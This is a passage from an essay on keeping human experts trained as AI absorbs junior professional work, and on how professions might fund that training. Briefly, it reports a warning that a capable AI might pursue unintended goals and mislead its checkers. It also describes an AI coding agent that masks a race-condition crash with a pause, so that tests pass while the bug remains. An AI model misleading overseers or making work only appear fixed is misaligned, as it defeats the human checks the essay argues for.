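Legal responsibility is a weaker reason to train experts. Courts hold lawyers responsible for what they file, but responsibility did not make the accountants at AccComp check their software's reports. The law may therefore still require a person to sign a document without ensuring that she understands it. Legislators could also make AI developers or their insurers pay for mistakes.

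People will also disagree about questions that greater accuracy cannot settle. A patient may prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects, while her family may want her to have the stronger treatment. Someone has to help them decide, and many people may want a human to do it. But explaining the options well might matter more in that role than finding errors in a diagnosis, so the need for a human there does not show that every doctor must learn to diagnose without AI.

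New situations are a better reason to keep experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI matches top human forecasters on standard questions, but that researchers think the best humans are still better at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AI that does well on familiar questions may not do as well on a new tax law or an unfamiliar disease. Experts will also make mistakes in such cases, but they can help check whether the AI does any better.

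Experts may also have to decide when AI can work alone. Events soon show which system was right in a forecasting tournament, but before AI can be tested on contracts or treatment plans, someone has to decide what a good answer looks like. To estimate its time horizons, METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, doing the tasks. A profession would need some experts to run such tests, though far fewer than it now uses to check routine work.

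People may still need to check AI after it becomes more capable than experts. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very capable AI soon, also warn that companies are not on track to make the AI researcher they describe pursue the goals its developers intend. If they are right, people would have even more reason to check AI's work, but ordinary training in law or medicine probably would not prepare them to notice if a far more capable system was misleading them.

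### Deciding before anyone knows

Professions have to decide whether to train beginners now, years before they can know whether they will need them.

| | Experts are needed later | Experts are not needed later |
|---|---|---|
| **Professions keep training them** | Experts can catch AI's mistakes, and the profession has paid for their training | AI works well alone, and much of the money and time spent on training was wasted |
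| **Professions stop training them** | Mistakes go unnoticed, and replacements may take a decade to train | Professions save the cost of training, and beginners can choose other work |

Training a group of experts is worthwhile, on average, if it costs less than the expected loss from not training them. That expected loss is the loss the profession would suffer if it needed the experts and didn't have them, multiplied by the chance that it will need them. If the loss would be ten times the cost of training, training is worthwhile when the chance of needing the experts is above 10 percent. If the loss would be one and a half times the cost, the chance has to be above 67 percent. Nobody has measured this loss for any profession. It is probably high for doctors who treat emergencies, and lower for analysts whose work a bank could delay or drop.

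The decision to keep training is also easier to reverse. If medical schools keep admitting students and learn in 2031 that AI no longer needs human checkers, they can stop admissions that year, though the classes that started from 2026 to 2030 will have trained for work that may not exist. If they stop admissions in 2026 and learn in 2031 that doctors are still needed, the students they admit then will not finish residency until 2038 to 2042, and money alone can't produce experienced doctors sooner.

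One year without new doctors would not cause a crisis. If doctors work for 35 years, each year's graduates make up about 3 percent of the profession, and older colleagues could retire later or use AI to see more patients. A ten-year gap would remove almost 30 percent of doctors, including nearly everyone due to take over from the oldest. This is a good argument for training some people every year, but it does not show that every profession should keep its present number of beginners. The argument is also weaker for software, where training a replacement might take only five to eight years.

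### The cost to people who train for work that disappears

A student who starts medical school at 22 and chooses one of the longest specialties will finish at 33. If AI has taken over the work by then, she will have spent eleven years preparing for it and may have borrowed heavily, expecting a salary she will never earn. Hospitals will have paid her during residency, but less than a qualified specialist earns. A law graduate may have three years of tuition to repay. A junior programmer earns a salary while she learns, so she probably loses less money, but she has still given up the chance to build a different career.

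The public benefits from having experts available in case AI proves unreliable, but these beginners bear much of the loss if it proves reliable. Students also consider their own prospects when choosing careers, so if enough of them believe the shorter forecasts, applications could fall even where schools and employers keep places open. A government or profession that wants to keep a reserve of experts could share the risk, for example by cancelling some student debt if the work disappears or by paying beginners more while they train.

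## How else could future experts gain experience?

Professions that keep training beginners will have to replace some of the practice AI has taken over. Proposals include simulators, rules about when learners may use AI, closer supervision and public money for training. To teach beginners as the original tasks did, a replacement has to let them make decisions and find out whether they were right. It also needs funding, and there should be evidence that beginners do better in real work afterwards.

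### Simulation and old cases

Nursing has the best evidence that practice away from the job can replace practice on it. *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned students to different amounts of simulation, which replaced up to half of their hours with patients. The trial covered ten nursing programmes, according to NCSBN, the council of the state boards that license US nurses. Students reached similar results by the end of their programmes. Managers then rated the graduates' competence after six weeks, three months and six months in their first jobs, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups at any point.

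Managers' ratings are a rough measure and could miss small differences. The students also spent at least half of the usual clinical hours with patients, so the study supports combining simulation with real work, not replacing real work altogether.

Surgical simulators improve skill, but few researchers have checked whether patients benefit. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* pools 30 randomised trials with 1,247 participants. Trainees who practised on simulators scored 0.82 standard deviations higher on surgical skill and operated faster, but only three of the trials reported results for patients. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* finds the same gap across healthcare, where most studies of patient outcomes are small and cover a single hospital.

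A good score on a simulator does not always predict good surgery. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* describes a study in which simulator scores predicted how well surgeons joined the bladder to the urethra in robotic prostate operations. In another study, scores on a different simulator did not correlate significantly with how well surgeons removed kidneys from pigs. *From Thoracotomy to Robotic Platforms in Thoracic Surgery* explains that developers often test a simulator by checking that experienced surgeons outscore novices. Such a test shows that the scores reflect something about surgical skill, but not that practising on the simulator makes novices operate better.

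AI could make simulation much cheaper in professions that depend on conversation. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), 25 trainee therapists practised with AI-simulated patients for five weeks. The researchers randomised what the trainees did after each session. The practice felt more useful to trainees when they both received AI feedback and had to reflect on particular things they had said, but learners' impressions are an unreliable guide to what they can do alone.

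Lawyers and financial analysts could also practise on old cases. A law firm could give an associate a ten-year-old contract, ask her which clauses worry her, then show her which one the parties later disputed. She would get feedback in an afternoon that might take years with a live contract. The firm would need to include contracts that caused no trouble, or she would learn to see a problem in every clause. A senior lawyer should also explain the outcome, because even a well-drafted clause can end in a dispute. This proposal is based on Kahneman and Klein's findings about feedback, not on a trial with lawyers.

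Neither method fully prepares people for new kinds of failure. As Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and an archive contains only past faults. Both methods also cost money. The review of obstetric and gynaecological training lists expensive equipment, too little protected time and a shortage of qualified teachers as the main obstacles. Old contracts need no special equipment, but someone has to choose them, remove confidential details and discuss the answers.

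### Trying first, then using AI

A common suggestion is that juniors attempt a task before they ask AI for help. Brcic and Frljic (2026), in *The Effortless Trap*, recommend a hard first attempt, then limited help from AI, then a final check without it. For a contract review, the procedure could work like this:

1. The associate reads the contract without AI and writes down which clauses are unusual and why.
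2. She asks the AI to criticise her list or give hints, not to write a complete review.
3. Wherever she and the AI disagree, she goes back to the contract and decides who is right.
4. She reviews a similar contract without AI, and her supervisor corrects it.

Brcic and Frljic suggest that if AI makes the task feel effortless, that is a warning sign that it is being used in the wrong place. Their paper is a framework for teachers, and they did not run a trial of the whole procedure.

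Some experiments have tested parts of it. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026), 105 university students read three short texts about social media and answered questions on them. One group could use AI throughout, and another could not use it at all. The third group could use AI only when a program allowed it, and the program was trained to wait until a student had struggled. All the students then did an unrelated drawing activity and took a test without AI.

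| Access to AI | Average test score out of 8 | Average number of AI requests |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 4.03 | 11.25 |
| When the program allowed it | 5.11 | 2.46 |
| Never | 5.25 | 0 |

Students with delayed access did significantly better than those who had AI throughout, but no better than those who never had it. About 43 percent of the delayed group never used AI, so the group may have done well simply because it used AI less. The researchers also assigned conditions by workshop session rather than by student, and there were only nine sessions, so other differences between sessions could have affected the scores.

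Other evidence is limited. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, summarises a mathematics study in which people learned most when they tried a problem before reading an AI explanation. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* proposes a trial on fact-checking, which is closer to what professional reviewers do. Some people would see the AI's verdict at once, others would have to judge the evidence first, and all would later check new claims without AI. The paper also discusses a fact-checking study with a delayed follow-up, but the measured difference between its interfaces was too uncertain to be conclusive.

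Trying a task before using AI also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time wrote the best essays when they got AI late in the task. When time was short, those who had AI from the start did best. The researchers measured the essays, not what people learned, but the result shows why a junior with a deadline might ignore a rule about trying first, and why a firm that wants her to follow it has to give her a later deadline.

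Employers could instead show juniors how they are using AI and let them decide whether to change. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant. The assistant gave general guidance unless participants explicitly asked for an answer. Between exercises, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skill.

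The message roughly halved the odds that participants asked for a complete answer, and it raised the odds of a correct answer on the later test without AI by 51 percent. A person who would otherwise have got 60 percent of the questions right would get about 69 percent right. The researchers also tried awarding 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, 5 points with an intermediate result from the AI, and 1 point with the complete answer. They found no evidence that the points changed how people used AI or how well they did on the test.

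A message like this would be easy to add to a coding assistant or a legal research tool. But professional work is harder to monitor than work on fractions, because a request for an explanation and a request for the answer can look much the same.

### Practice and tests without AI

Employers could also set aside regular periods in which juniors work without AI. A trial in a university course on mathematical proofs gives this idea limited support. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get AI support earlier in the course than 78 others. The students with early access did better on homework, but on the next exam, taken without AI, they averaged 70.0 points against 71.5 for the others, a difference that was not significant. Waiting for AI apparently did not reduce how much the second group learned.

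A general ban on AI could still do harm, since Contractor and Reyes found that students allowed to use AI learned more about an unfamiliar topic. It would make more sense to reserve practice without AI for the skills a junior will need when she checks AI's work. An associate might use AI to learn what a new regulation says, then apply the regulation to a client's contract without AI's help. She also has to make the decision herself, as shown by the pilots who steered by hand while a computer told them where to steer.

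Regular tests would show whether this practice is working. Everyday work with AI is a poor measure of what people can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found that people later performed worse without AI than their results with it had suggested.

Suppose a junior scores 80 on a test with AI and 60 without it. The gap shows how much AI helps her now, but not whether she has lost any skill, because she might have scored 50 without AI six months ago. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* separates current help from lost skill, and proposes comparing how people who practised in different ways perform on new cases and after a delay. An employer with only a few juniors could at least test each of them without AI every six months, using cases of similar difficulty. The tests would also give them some practice, especially if a supervisor goes through the answers.

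### Preceptors for programmers

The most detailed proposal for software is in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, and his colleague Scott Hanselman. They want companies to keep hiring juniors and to accept that the juniors will slow their teams down at first. Each junior would work on a real product for at least a year with a preceptor, a senior engineer trained to teach.

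Hanselman got the idea from his wife, who had a preceptor as a student nurse, according to LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026). In Heavybit's *The AI Preceptorship Model with Scott Hanselman*, he says that hospitals train nurses as preceptors and judge them by whether they turn new nurses into experienced ones. In many companies, though, senior programmers fit mentoring in around their own work.

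Under the proposal, each preceptor would have three to five juniors, whereas software teams commonly have about ten for each technical lead. The preceptor and the junior would direct AI agents together and then work out why the results fail. In a special mode for juniors, the coding assistant would ask questions before writing any code, test them on important decisions and track their weaknesses. Preceptors could also read juniors' conversations with the AI.

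A preceptor who reads those conversations would see the simple questions that the juniors in Bastos and Ribeiro's study had stopped asking their seniors. Some juniors might then take their most basic questions to another AI system to avoid looking foolish, so the preceptor would also have to make it safe to ask such questions.

The proposal would give juniors plenty of decisions and feedback, but Russinovich and Hanselman report no trial of it, and its numbers of juniors and months are their own estimates. The best related evidence is still Emanuel and colleagues' study of young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues.

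Checking work can quickly use up a teacher's time. One Google Summer of Code mentor told Xing and colleagues that reviewing took perhaps 20 to 30 percent longer when a contributor disclosed that AI had helped. For a preceptor who spent four hours a week with each of five juniors, a 25 percent increase would raise the total from 20 hours to 25, leaving little time for other work. Xing and colleagues recommend that organisations match the number of newcomers to the time mentors have, limit how many submissions each person can have open, and ask newcomers to check their work and prepare an explanation before a review. AI can also save mentors some time. One used it to transcribe meetings and summarise code changes, and said he would otherwise have struggled to manage.

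Employers would pay for the scheme. Russinovich and Hanselman told LeadDev that it would slow development and could be hard to sell to investors. They argue that hospitals use preceptors to retain staff who are expensive to replace. This may persuade companies whose engineers tend to stay, but other companies could still lose newly trained juniors to rivals. Russinovich and Hanselman also work for a company that sells AI coding tools, and their proposal assumes an almost unlimited budget for using them.

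### Juniors as reviewers of AI's work

Many advisers suggest that juniors check AI's drafts now that they no longer write their own. In *The AI-related leadership crisis that's only five years away*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Carina Cortez compares this to moving from doing homework to grading it. Cortez, who heads human resources at Cornerstone OnDemand, a company that sells training software, acknowledges that a grader needs a standard to judge against, enough knowledge to notice when something is wrong, and the confidence to overrule a system that sounds authoritative.

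Juniors used to develop judgment by doing entry-level work themselves. If checking AI's work requires that judgment, juniors without practice would already need the skill that checking is meant to teach them. They may approve most of what they see and learn that AI is usually right.

In an example from Russinovich and Hanselman, a program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. The AI agent added a short pause to the code, which could make the crash less common without fixing its cause. A junior who runs the tests and sees no crash might reasonably approve the change. She has then made a decision and received quick feedback, but that feedback wrongly suggests the bug is fixed.

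Beginners can still learn from reviewing AI drafts if someone who knows the right answers shares them. A supervisor could plant errors in the drafts, as Raka and colleagues proposed for medical notes. Suppose a partner gives an associate 20 contracts, eight of which contain a planted error. She flags ten, and six of those contain an error, so she has missed two errors and raised four false alarms. The partner needs both numbers, because an associate who flagged all 20 would catch every error without showing any judgment. He then goes through the missed errors and the wrongly flagged clauses with her.

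The errors planted in training contracts should resemble the ones AI makes, including missing clauses, and should become rarer as the trainee improves. If almost half the contracts in every exercise are faulty, she may not stay as alert at work, where most drafts are fine. A firm could occasionally plant an error in real work too, as long as reviewers know about the practice and someone removes the error before the client sees the document. The method is cheap because AI can write most of the errors, but it is still a proposal. Researchers would need to test whether people trained this way catch more real mistakes months later.

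### What employers have announced

Employers' announcements are weak evidence about training because they usually describe hiring or activity instead of what people learned. Amazon's 11,000 interns and new graduates show that the company still recruits beginners, but not what they can do without AI after a year. Cortez says her company lets staff take short assignments outside their normal jobs, which she believes builds judgment, but she gives no results. Her company's survey of 2,000 workers suggests that many employers do much less. Of the Gen Z workers who used AI at work, 59 percent said their organisation had never given them formal training in it.

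Employers could also pay juniors for time to practise. A law firm that bills an associate at $500 an hour would give up as much as $50,000 a year if it gave her 100 hours to practise. It would lose less if AI had left her without enough work to fill her day, because she could practise in hours it could not have billed. However, she would then also bring in less income to cover her salary, which is the problem Garicano described.

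### Who could pay, and who could insist?

Garicano, in the Silicon Continent post on Becker's problem, sets three conditions for any solution:

- It has to shorten the time a beginner needs to reach the supervision threshold, while still giving her the experience that expert judgment depends on.
- It has to find money for training if clients no longer pay for juniors' routine work.
- It has to keep working as AI improves and the threshold rises.

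Old cases and simulations could meet the first condition, because they can give a beginner more varied problems in a month than ordinary work would. The third condition is a reason to teach skills that outlast particular tools. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that universities should teach general principles that apply to many kinds of work, so that graduates can judge AI's output and be worth hiring from the start. Universities would then take on some of the cost from employers, and students might pay for it through fees.

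The second condition is harder to meet. Kellogg Insight describes two ways to replace the income from juniors' work. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay after their training, or the government could offer grants or loans. Agreeing to lower pay leaves beginners with most of the risk that AI will later take over the work they trained for, while taxpayers share that risk if the government offers grants.

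A wage subsidy addresses firms' fear that staff will leave once trained. Suppose a junior costs a firm $100,000 in her first year and produces work worth $40,000. If the government refunds $60,000, the firm breaks even for the year, whether or not a rival then hires her. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. The post does not report whether trainees became better at their jobs. Some firms would also claim the subsidy for training they would have provided anyway.

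Garicano also suggests that competing firms could share the cost of training through an industry scheme, so that a firm hiring another's trainee would already have helped pay for the training. If membership were voluntary, firms could stay out and still hire the people it trained. A training levy avoids this by charging every employer in an industry and giving the money to those that train. Both would fund training directly, unlike the subsidy for new tasks that Afrouzi and colleagues proposed, but they would still need a way to distinguish good training from courses that employees merely attend.

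Licensing bodies could require practice without AI, using the nursing trial as a model for setting the rule. NCSBN's *Simulation Study* describes three stages: a survey of how nursing schools used simulation, the randomised trial, and a follow-up of graduates at work. Bodies that license lawyers or accountants could likewise test how much supervised work trainees need to do without AI before setting a requirement. They could set it in pieces of work corrected by a supervisor rather than in hours, which would avoid the main weakness of the 1,500-hour rule for pilots. Employers would bear much of the cost through slower work and supervisors' time, and would probably pass some of it on to clients.

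| Remedy | Skill it trains | Strength of evidence | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Carrying out procedures and handling known problems | Good in nursing; good for surgical skill but thin for patients' results | Schools and employers |
| Old cases with known outcomes | Spotting problems that normally take years to appear | Indirect, from research on feedback | Employers or professional bodies |
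| Trying first, then using AI | Reaching a view before seeing the AI's | Mixed, mostly from short experiments | Employers, through slower work |
| Messages about one's own AI use | Deciding when to ask for help | One large experiment, on fractions | Software makers or employers, at low cost |
| Periods and tests without AI | Working alone | Limited for the periods; good reasons to use tests as a measure | Employers or licensing bodies |
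| Preceptors | Finding faults and judging designs | Indirect, from engineers who sat near experienced colleagues | Employers |
| Reviewing drafts with planted errors | Catching AI's mistakes | A proposal, not yet tested | Employers and schools |
| Subsidies, levies and shared schemes | Depends on the training they fund | Mainly economic argument | Taxpayers or all employers in an industry |
| Licensing rules | Whatever the rule requires | Weak for counting hours; the nursing trial shows how to test a rule | Employers, trainees and clients |
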